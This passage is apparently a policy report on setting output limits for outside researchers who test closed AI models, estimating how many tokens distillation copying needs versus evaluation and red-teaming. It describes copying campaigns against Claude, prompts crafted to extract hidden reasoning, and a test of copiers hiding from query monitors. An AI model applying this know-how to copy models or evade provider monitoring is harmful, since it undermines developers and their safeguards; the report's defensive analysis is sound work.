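# Research output volumes and distillation: setting output limits for outside researchers using closed AI models

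## What distillation is and why research outputs can serve it

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the method widely used and legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation works just as well when the teacher belongs to someone else. A competitor who collects enough of a model's answers can train a student on them without access to the teacher's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model.

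Outside researchers also collect a model's answers in bulk. Universities, government institutes and independent testing organizations test commercial models for dangerous abilities, try to defeat their safeguards and study how they work inside. A company that gives them access has to decide how much output they may generate and how much they may keep. To do so, it needs to know how much output is needed to copy a model, how much is needed for research, and whether the gap is wide enough for a single limit to allow research but prevent copying.

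### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation as Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the unit of text it reads and writes, which is roughly three-quarters of an English word. These probabilities carry more information than the one token the teacher picks. Many companies have since stopped releasing them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that "distillation" now also covers sending prompts to a strong model, saving its replies and using the pairs as training data.

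In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) used the simplest form of this newer procedure to test defenses against it. Jiang assembled 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests such as summaries and explanations. The teacher, an openly available model named Qwen3-14B that stood in for a commercial one, answered each prompt once, and Jiang saved the answers. The student, a smaller model named Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was then trained on those answers without further use of the teacher. Given each prompt, the student predicted the saved answer one token at a time, while the training program adjusted a small set of added weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. After three passes through the prompts and answers, Jiang tested the student on separate benchmarks.

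The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* that the student's performance depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. A limit on outputs is worth considering only because their quantity matters.

Volume is an imperfect measure, however, because a teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the scores then guide the student's next round of training. A score alone takes only a few tokens, but copiers often want more. The Forum describes them asking for the full reasoning behind each grade, which raises the token count again.

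### Why a saved transcript is already a training pair

A researcher who tests a model keeps the prompt, the answer and usually a score. Without the score, that record has the same parts as a line in Jiang's dataset and only needs reformatting to become one. Jiang thinks a provider can't distinguish a copying query from a legitimate one when it arrives. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that every copying method it lists has harmless uses.

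A research record may even be better training material than what a copier would gather unaided. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that good prompts are costly to produce at scale, and a research benchmark already contains many of them. The copier can also use the scores to decide which answers to discard before training.

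Repeated prompts, by contrast, make outputs less useful to a copier than their volume suggests. Libon and colleagues distinguish a copier's query budget, the total number of calls to the model, from the data budget, the number of distinct prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks 50 times each to get a reliable success rate. That makes 5,000 calls but only 100 prompts, and a student model probably learns less from the fiftieth attempt at one problem than from a new problem. Two projects with equal token counts can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to a copier.

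Commercial providers look for patterns of prompts that suggest copying. Anthropic says that a single prompt from a copying campaign may seem benign, but that the campaign becomes apparent when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. A benchmark run has most of these features, but not the coordinated accounts. A known researcher working under a signed agreement wouldn't use coordinated accounts either, whether honest or not, so the pattern is weaker evidence about researchers than about anonymous customers.

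Contracts face the same difficulty. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defense institute RUSI, recommends that agreements with evaluators forbid "distillation-style" data logging. An evaluator's ordinary log could fit that description, so such a clause can restrict how the researcher uses the log but can hardly forbid keeping one.

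### The enclave and the people who work in it

The models in this report are closed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines a closed-weight model as one that outsiders can use only through a programming interface or something similar, without access to its code or weights. Most outside testers today have black-box access, meaning they can only send prompts and read replies. Some research needs more access, such as to the activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Developers hesitate to grant that access because it brings outsiders closer to the weights.

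An enclave is a controlled computing environment meant to ease that worry. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe one version in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, a company that supplies the technology. The developer loads the weights and the software that runs them, and the researcher brings test questions and code. Both sides agree on the computation beforehand and receive cryptographic proof of what ran. The weights stay in the enclave, and the researcher receives only the results. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested this arrangement on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, using tools that copied out its activations as it ran. The encrypted hardware slowed the work by 33 to 38 percent, which is tolerable for most studies.

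Anything a researcher takes out of the enclave is an export, and the operator can restrict and monitor the channel it leaves through. Under the strict arrangement that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, researchers can take out only agreed results. A looser arrangement would let them read transcripts inside the enclave and take some out, subject to any review the operator applies.

Four kinds of research produce the output at issue. Evaluations give the model tasks and score its performance to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Red-teaming means trying to get past a model's safeguards, usually with many variations on a hostile prompt. Preference-data collection gathers two or more answers to the same prompt and records which one a person or another model judges better. Interpretability work examines activations and other internals to explain how the model arrives at its output.

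### What a limit counts

A limit can apply to what the model generates, what the researcher can read, or what leaves the enclave. Suppose a model generates 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token answer, for a total of 10,000 tokens. If the provider replaces the reasoning with a 500-token summary, the researcher sees 2,500 tokens. If the researcher takes out only the fact that the answer was correct, the export is a few bytes. An allowance of "10,000 tokens" could apply to any of these amounts unless the provider specifies which one.

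Providers often withhold the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out its answer, partly to hinder copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) explains that extracting this text can expose information absent from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. When Jiang removed the worked steps from the teacher's answers, the student's score on a mathematics test fell from 67.8 to 31.4 percent. Its programming score did not fall, presumably because a finished program already shows most of the reasoning behind it. Jiang tested one small student with a teacher from the same model family, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other pairs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) includes a consistent finding. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block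 model distillation*, OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from summaries.

Researchers may receive raw reasoning traces that customers do not. Hurel and colleagues sort access into three levels and place these traces at the middle one, along with token probabilities. Sokhansanj argued in July 2026 that copiers get only the kind of output any legitimate user could get, but acknowledged that the case would change if they obtained full reasoning chains or probabilities. A researcher with middle-level access has both, so their transcripts are likely to be more useful to a copier, per token, than a customer's.

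Exported output matters most for copying a model, because the student model is trained outside. Researchers can't export more than the model generates, and generated output is easy to meter, but limiting it also counts text that never leaves. Visible output falls between the two, because a person can retype or photograph a screen, though slowly.

A cap limits total output, while a rate limit restricts only the amount per day or per second. At one million tokens a day, an evaluator with five days can generate five million tokens, and one with a year can generate 365 million. Five days is a realistic period, since *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluations ran from under a week to more than 20 working days. A rate limit therefore restricts an evaluator with little time more than someone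 who can take months to copy the model.

Existing security proposals include both rate limits and total caps. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting advanced models, places weights in isolated "weight enclaves" with a limit on outbound bandwidth, which restricts the rate of transfer. Larger transfers may still go out on encrypted physical media. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model output, discusses a cap on the total number of bits that leave a data center. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that.

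Comparing such limits means converting between units. English text comes to about four bytes per token, so, as an illustration:

- 1,000 answers × 10,000 tokens = 10 million tokens
- 10 million tokens × 4 bytes = about 40 megabytes of text

The length of an answer is the least certain part of the calculation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the copying campaigns Anthropic reported amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. A short chat reply might be 300 tokens. A limit of 1,000 exchanges could thus release anywhere from 300,000 to 25 million tokens, which is a good reason to write limits in tokens. Byte limits have a weakness too, because text compresses well and a 40-megabyte file can leave as a much smaller one.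 But activations are numbers rather than text, so only a byte limit counts them.

A limit designed to protect weights does little against distillation. Under a 10-gigabyte limit, someone could take out less than 2 percent of the weights of a model the size of GLM-5.1, even at one byte per weight. But the same limit would allow 2.5 billion tokens of plain text, or 250,000 of the long answers in the example, and more if the text were compressed.

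### The decision and its two errors

Whoever sets a limit must choose an amount, a unit, a point at which to count and a time period, and can make the limit too strict or too loose.

A limit that is too strict blocks real research. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on commercial access may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results, and that restricted access in general makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability. A developer might then release a model based on a test too small to have found the problem.

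If a limit is too loose, someone can collect enough outputs to copy the model's abilities. The developer can't reliably recall those outputs, and the Frontier Model Forum stresses that a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safety measures. How much harm this causes is disputed. Sokhansanj holds that nobody yet knows how far distillation advances models near the frontier, and asks for studies before stronger restrictions. CNAS considers the evidence sufficient to act on, though it concedes that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Sokhansanj's caution about the size of the effect seems better founded. Some limit is justified while that question is still open, because avoiding even a modest chance of irreversible loss is worth some inconvenience to researchers.

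The chance that a vetted researcher would leak is probably small. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through query access as medium. But Anthropic lists security research programs and educational accounts among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Those accounts were on its commercial service, which checks users less strictly than an enclave operator would. Copying models through the commercial service is also getting harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. If that holds, copiers will find access through research programs more attractive.

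## Estimating how much output copying needs

Copying a model has no fixed price in tokens. The amount depends on which ability the copier wants, how much of it the student already has, and how well the copier chooses prompts. An estimate is still possible once whoever sets the limit names the ability to protect and decides how large a gain in an outside model would count as a loss. A developer might decide, for example, that its outputs must not raise a competitor's score on a test of finding software flaws by more than ten points. The output needed is then roughly:

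- output tokens = distinct useful examples × tokens per example ÷ share of the output that is useful

If a student model needs 3,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each to learn an ability, the copier needs 6 million tokens. If only half the output concerns that ability, the copier has to collect 12 million. Experiments give a rough idea of how many examples are needed, and anyone with access to the model can measure their length. The share of output that is useful depends on what the copier asks for. A cautious estimate uses a share of 1, because someone who wants to copy an ability has little reason to ask about anything else.

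### Elicitation and extraction

The number of examples needed to copy a skill depends most on what the student model can already do. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) distinguishes elicitation, which is distillation that brings out a skill the student already has, from extraction, which gives the student a skill it lacks. Khilar trained small students on different numbers of prompt-answer pairs, then tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems.

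The student in the elicitation test was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters that could solve about a third of the problems before any training. It gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts, 7.5 from 300 and 8.6 from 900, so the extra prompts did not help. Khilar's explanation is that the student could already do the mathematics and only had to learn how to lay out an answer, for which 100 examples were enough. A larger student on harder problems showed the same pattern, gaining 12.0 points from 1,000 prompts and 11.6 from 4,000.

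For extraction, Khilar used SmolLM2-360M, which initially solved 3.5 percent of problems. It gained 7.5 points from 1,000 prompts, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. After the first thousand, each additional thousand prompts added an average of about 1.5 points up to 3,000, and about 0.8 points from there to 10,000. Copying did not suddenly succeed at any point, and even after 10,000 prompts the student solved fewer than one problem in five. An output limit reduces the copier's gain, but someone still has to decide how much gain is acceptable.

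With a cap of 1,000 examples, the extraction student would have lost about half of what it gained from 10,000, and the elicitation student would have lost nothing. Caps are therefore a poor defense against elicitation. This weakness is less serious because elicitation can only bring out abilities the student already has, and developers mostly want to protect abilities that their competitors' models lack. The worrying exception is a dangerous skill that is dormant in an openly available model, because a hundred good examples might be enough to bring it out.

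Khilar's numbers have serious limits, and the shape of the curve is better evidence than the particular values. SmolLM2-360M is about one two-thousandth the size of GLM-5.1, the model that Pour Demain tested in an enclave. The extraction results rest on two training runs per setting and one benchmark of 400 problems, so each percentage point represents only four problems. The answers came from existing datasets, not from a live teacher. The estimate of 10,000 could be too high, because a larger student probably learns more from each example, or too low, because a skill such as carrying out a long software project is harder than school arithmetic.

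Commercial models can act as teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small student, Llama-3.2-3B, was trained on reasoning traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student's GSM8K score rose from 0.76 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, depending on the teacher. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised it only to 3.4 percent. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the traces raised the student's score from 1 percent to between 12 and 16 percent, while answers alone raised it to 11 percent. A starting score below 1 percent on GSM8K's grade-school problems suggests that the untrained student often failed to give its answer in the expected form. If so, part of the gain of more than 50 points came from eliciting ability the student already had.

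### A benchmark where more queries did not help

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that compared four methods of copying Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the teacher, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the student, at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Its results seem at first to show that volume hardly matters. The table gives the student's average score, in percent, over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

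| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD: train directly on the teacher's answers | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| SODA: also train on comparisons of teacher and student answers | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| QEDKS: generate follow-up questions from earlier answers | 59.9 | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| Model Leeching: keep only the extracted answer text | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.3 |

Collecting 10,000 answers may still be more harmful than collecting 100. The student's maker had already trained it to follow instructions, so it probably had little left to learn from a larger model of the same family on general tests like these. Four-fifths of the shared pool of queries were ordinary chat requests, which teach little about any one skill. The comparison also starts at 100 queries, so it doesn't measure what the first 100 contributed.

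The training procedure may also partly explain the flat scores. Liu and colleagues kept each method's training settings the same at every budget. With 10,000 queries, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the SeqKD student's answers rose from 12 to 46 percent. A determined copier would notice this repetition and adjust the settings. The flat scores fit Khilar's account of elicitation, but they provide little evidence about a student that lacks the skill.

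### From examples to tokens

Setting a cap in tokens requires an estimate of the length of each example, and lengths vary widely. *Compress-Distill* (2026) kept 283,335 correct reasoning traces that Qwen3.5-397B produced on questions from twelve datasets. Traces averaged about 600 tokens for simple arithmetic and about 6,900 for graduate-level science questions. Weighted by the number of traces in each dataset, the overall average is about 2,500 tokens, for a total of about 700 million.

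The number of tokens needed for copying depends as much on the teacher model as on the subject. On one set of algebra questions, Qwen3.5-397B averaged 3,427 tokens per correct trace and gpt-oss-120B averaged 1,166, so the same number of examples from Qwen would use about three times as much of a token cap. Whoever sets the cap should measure typical lengths on the model in question, and measure them again when a new version replaces it.

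The right limit also depends on whether it counts generated or exported tokens. *Compress-Distill* discarded wrong answers, as most copiers would. Discarded answers count toward a cap on generated tokens but not toward a cap on exported tokens, so an export cap has to be lower to give the same protection.

Published training sets give a rough idea of how much output copying needs. Two well-known reasoning sets from 2025, s1 and LIMO, contain 1,000 and 817 examples. The set that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to distill its R1 model into smaller ones contains about 800,000.

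Among the 2026 datasets, the one from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* is especially relevant because its teacher was a closed commercial model. Claude Opus 5 produced 6,865 examples on discovering materials and 6,000 on how DNA regulates genes. Anthropic withholds the model's real reasoning, so the researchers prompted it to include a reasoning trace in its answers. The whole job cost $1,661.63. At $25 per million output tokens, that would buy at most about 66 million, even if nothing was spent on input.

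At the larger end, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses 536,258 chat examples with about 906 million tokens of training text. That is about 1,700 tokens per example, though the researchers dropped every conversation longer than 8,192 tokens, which lowers the average.

| Training set | Examples | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 2–6 million (estimate) |
| s1 | 1,000 | 2.5–7 million (estimate) |
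| Claude Opus 5 traces, gene regulation | 6,000 | under 15 million |
| Claude Opus 5 traces, materials | 6,865 | under 53 million |
| *Compress-Distill*, Qwen3.5-397B traces | 283,335 | about 700 million |
| *Effective Teacher Support* | 536,258 | about 906 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation set | about 800,000 | 2–5.6 billion (estimate) |

The estimates assume 2,500 to 7,000 tokens per example. The low figure is the average trace length in *Compress-Distill*, and the high figure is the trace length in its longest category. The size of a training set is only the amount its makers chose to collect, which may be more than they needed.

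### What copying campaigns took

Providers report far larger volumes. In February 2026, Anthropic described three campaigns against its Claude models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added several more, including the largest the company had measured.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | reported February 2026 | reasoning, grading answers |
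| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | reported February 2026 | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | reported February 2026 | coding agents, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days, March–April 2026 | reworking and judging coding sessions |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July 2026 | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May–July 2026 | reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |
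| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days, June–July 2026 | mostly cleaning reasoning text already extracted |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days, July 2026 | reasoning, partly from its own customers' requests |

Other providers have reported smaller numbers. Lawfare, a website on national security law, mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries.

The NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges since late 2024. This vague total is best read as a minimum, because Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would come to 151 billion tokens at only 1,000 tokens each. At the 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange implied by Nathan Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns, they would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion.

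These figures measure how much output the companies took, which may be more than they needed to copy a model. The companies had little reason to stop once they had enough. The proxy services they relied on often paid with stolen cards and account keys, so an extra million exchanges may have cost them little. A cap set somewhere below these figures may therefore still allow copying.

Many of the exchanges were not training examples. Zhipu made more than 3 million requests in ten days, most of them to clean up text it had already extracted. Alibaba also had Claude help build its software for training models, and DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests just to find out which tricks would make Claude reveal its reasoning, and most of them failed. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests on to Claude, the customers chose the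 prompts, and many of those prompts presumably taught the student model nothing new. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so some of the collecting was also repeat work.

Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer. Anthropic has an interest in presenting distillation as a serious threat, but it can also run the experiment properly because it has the teacher model and can train any student models it likes. The claim is also consistent with the much smaller training sets described above.

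The reported volumes are not a reliable upper bound either. Anthropic can count only exchanges with Claude, but the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models the companies copied. A company that wanted to match a leading model in every respect might need more output than it took from any one provider.

### Queries, prompts and the interface

Two copiers with the same number of tokens can end up with very different student models. Libon and colleagues describe a copier by its query budget (total calls), its data budget (distinct prompts) and its interface. The interface covers everything the copier can send to the model, everything the provider does to the reply before releasing it, and everything the copier gets back. For example, an interface may let the user write the opening words of the model's reply, replace the reasoning with a summary, or return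 token probabilities.

Libon and colleagues tested the framework on a defense called antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher toward words that are likely to harm a student trained on them. They held the data budget at 5,231 school mathematics problems and raised the query budget from one call per problem to four, so the copier could ask again whenever an answer was wrong. At the three mildest settings of the defense, two calls per problem brought the student's score almost back to what it would have been without the defense. With the defense off, the extra calls made almost no difference.

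That second result is more useful for research access because evaluators need the model's normal output. A defense that distorts the output would also distort their measurements. For normal output, the result supports counting distinct prompts rather than calls.

Khilar's experiments also show that a student can gain less from more queries once good prompts run out. One simulated copier could use only questions that real users had asked a chatbot, and only 2,933 of those were about mathematics. The student gained 2.2 points from 3,000 queries but only 1.5 from 10,000. At 10,000, the copier was reusing prompts, and more than two-thirds of the set covered other subjects. Khilar ran this test to find out how much hiding from a monitor hinders a copier. In a separate test, the student learned about as much from a set in which half the prompts were irrelevant as from a set half the size, so the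 estimate divides by the useful share.

Better prompts can considerably reduce the number of examples needed. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with a student model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. With 1,000 queries per method, the student reached 63.3 percent with the method that generated its own follow-up questions and 57.6 percent with the one that used a fixed list.

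Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *BRIDGE*, went further and used a helper model of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They had it attempt a set of questions with known correct answers, then sent the teacher only about 3 to 5 percent of the set, choosing questions that were hard for the helper and different from one another. They trained the helper on the teacher's replies, had it write explanations for the whole set, and trained a student of less than a billion parameters on those explanations. On medical, legal and financial questions, this student did better than one trained directly on the teacher's answers to every question.

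A serious competitor would probably save less than the tenfold reduction in queries suggests. The method puts a mid-sized helper model between the teacher and a tiny one, and a company that wants a strong model would be training something at least as capable as the helper. Choosing questions carefully would still help the company, so a prudent estimate for setting a cap should allow for some saving.

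How much each example teaches depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning the interface returns. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained to carry out tasks on websites succeeded 41.5 percent of the time when the teacher's examples included full reasoning and 33.6 percent when they included none. When each passage of reasoning was cut off after 500 characters, success fell to 31.0 percent, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought. *The Distillation Game* reports that summaries of reasoning teach less than full traces but still teach something. A limit based on experience with customers, who receive summaries, would therefore be too loose for researchers who receive raw traces.

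### Ranges for three kinds of copying

The evidence supports ranges that span several orders of magnitude. The ranges below assume that every prompt is distinct and useful and that the copier can see the full reasoning.

| What the copier wants | Distinct examples | Tokens per example | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow skill the student already has | 100–1,000 | 600–7,000 | 60,000–7 million |
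| A narrow skill the student lacks | 1,000–10,000 | 600–7,000 | 600,000–70 million |
| A broad reasoning style | 1,000–800,000 | 2,500–7,000 | 2.5 million–5.6 billion |
| A wholesale copy | 1–150 million | 2,500–25,000 | 2.5 billion–3.8 trillion |

The figures for narrow skills are the best supported. The example counts come from Khilar's curves, and the two sets of Claude Opus 5 traces fall inside the range for a skill the student lacks. For such a skill, 10 million tokens is a reasonable single figure, or about 4,000 examples of average length. Some copying would succeed with less, since the student in Khilar's test got almost half its eventual gain from the first tenth of the examples. A developer who can't tolerate even a modest gain should therefore start from the low end of the range.

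The range for a broad reasoning style is wide because it covers two situations. The low end, the size of s1 and LIMO, applies to a student that already reasons well and needs only examples of longer, more careful answers. The high end, the size of DeepSeek's set, applies when a copier wants the style to carry over to many subjects. Few developers can know which kind of student would be trained on leaked outputs. The low end is the safer assumption because capable models are now free to download.

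The figures for wholesale copying are closer to guesswork, because no published experiment has copied an entire leading model and measured the result. The upper end is the amount Alibaba took, assuming the longest estimated length per exchange. The lower end assumes that copying a whole model takes more examples than copying its reasoning, and that Anthropic is right that the campaigns took more than they needed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That is a weaker claim than saying the models do match. Khilar cites earlier research in which student models picked up a commercial model's style far more readily than its abilities, and the companies also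 did a good deal of their own training.

A developer can narrow these ranges for its own model at modest cost. It could train copies of the strongest openly available student on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of its model's answers in the area it wants to protect, and plot the gains. The answers would be cheap, since the two Claude Opus 5 sets, which total nearly 13,000 examples, cost less than $1,700 at list price. The developer would have to repeat the test as better open models appear. Each new one is likely to have some skills its predecessors lacked, and for those skills the number of examples a copier needs could fall from thousands to about a hundred.

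## Counting the output of evaluations and red-teaming

The output of an evaluation is the product of four numbers:

- output tokens = tasks × repeats × settings × output tokens per rollout

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at one task. Evaluators repeat each task because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A setting is any condition that requires running the whole set of tasks again, such as a higher level of reasoning effort, a larger token allowance or different software around the model. For example, 200 tasks run five times each at two levels of effort make 2,000 rollouts. At 5,000 tokens each, they produce 10 million output tokens.

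The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, plans its evaluations in a similar way. In *Optimal stopping*, AISI multiplies tasks by repetitions to get the number of trials. Settings are easier to overlook, although evaluators have to rerun the entire evaluation for each one. An evaluator can fix the number of tasks, repetitions and settings in advance, but has to measure the length of a rollout because it depends on the model.

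### A worked count

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes enough detail to work through the formula. It runs each new model through an index of nine evaluations, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the tasks and repeats for each.

| Evaluation | Kind of work | Tasks | Repeats | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
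| HLE-Diamond | expert-level questions | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows in business software | 657 | 1 | 657 |
| GDP.pdf | questions about long documents | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to software projects | 132 | 3 | 396 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work at a command line | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| CritPt v2 | physics problems | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | general work at a command line | 66 | 3 | 198 |
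| AA-Briefcase | office projects | 91 | 1 | 91 |
| **Total** | | **5,156** | | **6,252** |

In November 2026 the firm ran this index on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model used 28.3 billion input tokens and produced 275 million output tokens. That is an average of about 44,000 output tokens per rollout over 6,252 rollouts.

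Rollout lengths vary widely around the average. If the 4,000 rollouts on factual and expert questions took 7,000 tokens each, they would total only 28 million tokens, and the other 2,252 rollouts would average about 110,000 each. An evaluator who estimates the length of a coding task from that of a question-and-answer task could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The median for comparable models on the same index was much lower, at 72.8 million tokens, or about 12,000 per rollout. A cap that just covered the median model would have stopped the Fable 5.2 run about a quarter of the way through. The tasks and repeats were the same, so a limit based on an older model's output may not fit a newer one.

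Another leading model produced a similar volume in an earlier run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives 260 million output tokens for that model in September 2026, against a median of 88 million. The firm used an older version of the index with ten evaluations, so the two runs are only loosely comparable. The whole run cost $8,708, of which output tokens, at $20 per million, accounted for about $5,200. Few serious evaluators would find such a sum prohibitive, so price alone will not keep their output small.

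### Why agents read far more than they write

Fable 5.2 processed about 103 input tokens for every token it generated. This is mainly because five of the nine evaluations test agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. After each action, the agent receives the result and processes the whole history again to choose its next action. That history includes its instructions, its earlier actions and every result so far.

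Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results, which adds 2,000 tokens to the history.

- Written: 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens
- Read: 50 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2.7 million tokens

The agent has read 108 tokens for each one it wrote, close to the ratio in the Fable 5.2 run. Reading grows faster than writing. With 200 steps, the agent would write four times as much but read about fifteen times as much, unless its software shortened the history. Artificial Analysis allows up to 50 steps in its business-software test and up to 500 in its office projects.

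Providers usually store the processed history and charge much less for reading it again (98 percent less for Fable 5.2). This caching lowers the bill but not the number of tokens read.

Most of what an agent reads is of little use to someone trying to copy the model. It consists of the evaluator's own instructions, files and tool results, along with earlier model output that was already counted when the model generated it. A limit on total tokens would therefore restrict evaluators about a hundred times more tightly than the same limit on output. An evaluator who asks for 30 billion total tokens may need permission to generate fewer than 300 million.

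The researcher may also see only part of what the model generates. Artificial Analysis uses the provider's token counts where it can, and those counts include reasoning as well as answers. In the earlier example, the provider replaced the reasoning with a summary, and the researcher saw 2,500 of the 10,000 tokens generated. If the same proportion applied to the Fable 5.2 run, about 69 million of its 275 million tokens would be visible.

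### Larger agent studies

Academic studies usually compare several models, which multiplies the total but not the output of any one of them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They ran 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000 and logged 2.5 billion tokens. Simple division gives:

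- 2.5 billion ÷ 21,730 = about 115,000 tokens per rollout
- 2.5 billion ÷ 9 = about 278 million tokens per model
- $40,000 ÷ 21,730 = about $1.84 per rollout

For a developer who supplied only one of the nine models, the relevant figure is the 278 million, not the 2.5 billion. Even that is an upper limit on output, because the logs of model calls include input as well.

The share of tokens that the models wrote is uncertain. If it was 1 percent, as in the Fable 5.2 run, each model wrote about 2.8 million tokens. But the study's average cost of $16 per million tokens seems high for that mix, since even the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. Either the models wrote a considerable share of the tokens, or the total leaves out some of the repeated reading, or the bill includes other costs. A count of "logged tokens" is a poor basis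 for a limit until the evaluator says what it includes.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort and tried different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. More effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On one web benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold cost $171 and $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Finding either result required testing these extra settings.

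A robotics study from November 2026 used far more tokens. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had commercial models direct simulated robots, often by writing programs that control them. The study took 50 days and used over 42 billion tokens, at a list price of more than $120,000. Lai and colleagues counted 489,380 rollouts, but dividing tokens by rollouts would be misleading because in many rollouts the robot followed a program that a model had written earlier, without calling the model.

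If the models wrote 1 percent of the 42 billion tokens, they produced about 420 million. Three models covered most of the studies, so the most heavily used one may have written well over 100 million. The detailed logs cover 35.8 billion tokens and $95,600, an average of $2.67 per million tokens. That average is consistent with a small written share, since it is below the $4 per million that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three main models, costs for tokens read at full price.

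The length of each task can matter more than the number of tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI raised its allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, and gave the latest models more than 100 million.

AISI's comparison included 78 short hacking exercises. If an evaluator ran each of them ten times and the model used the full allowance every time, the totals would be:

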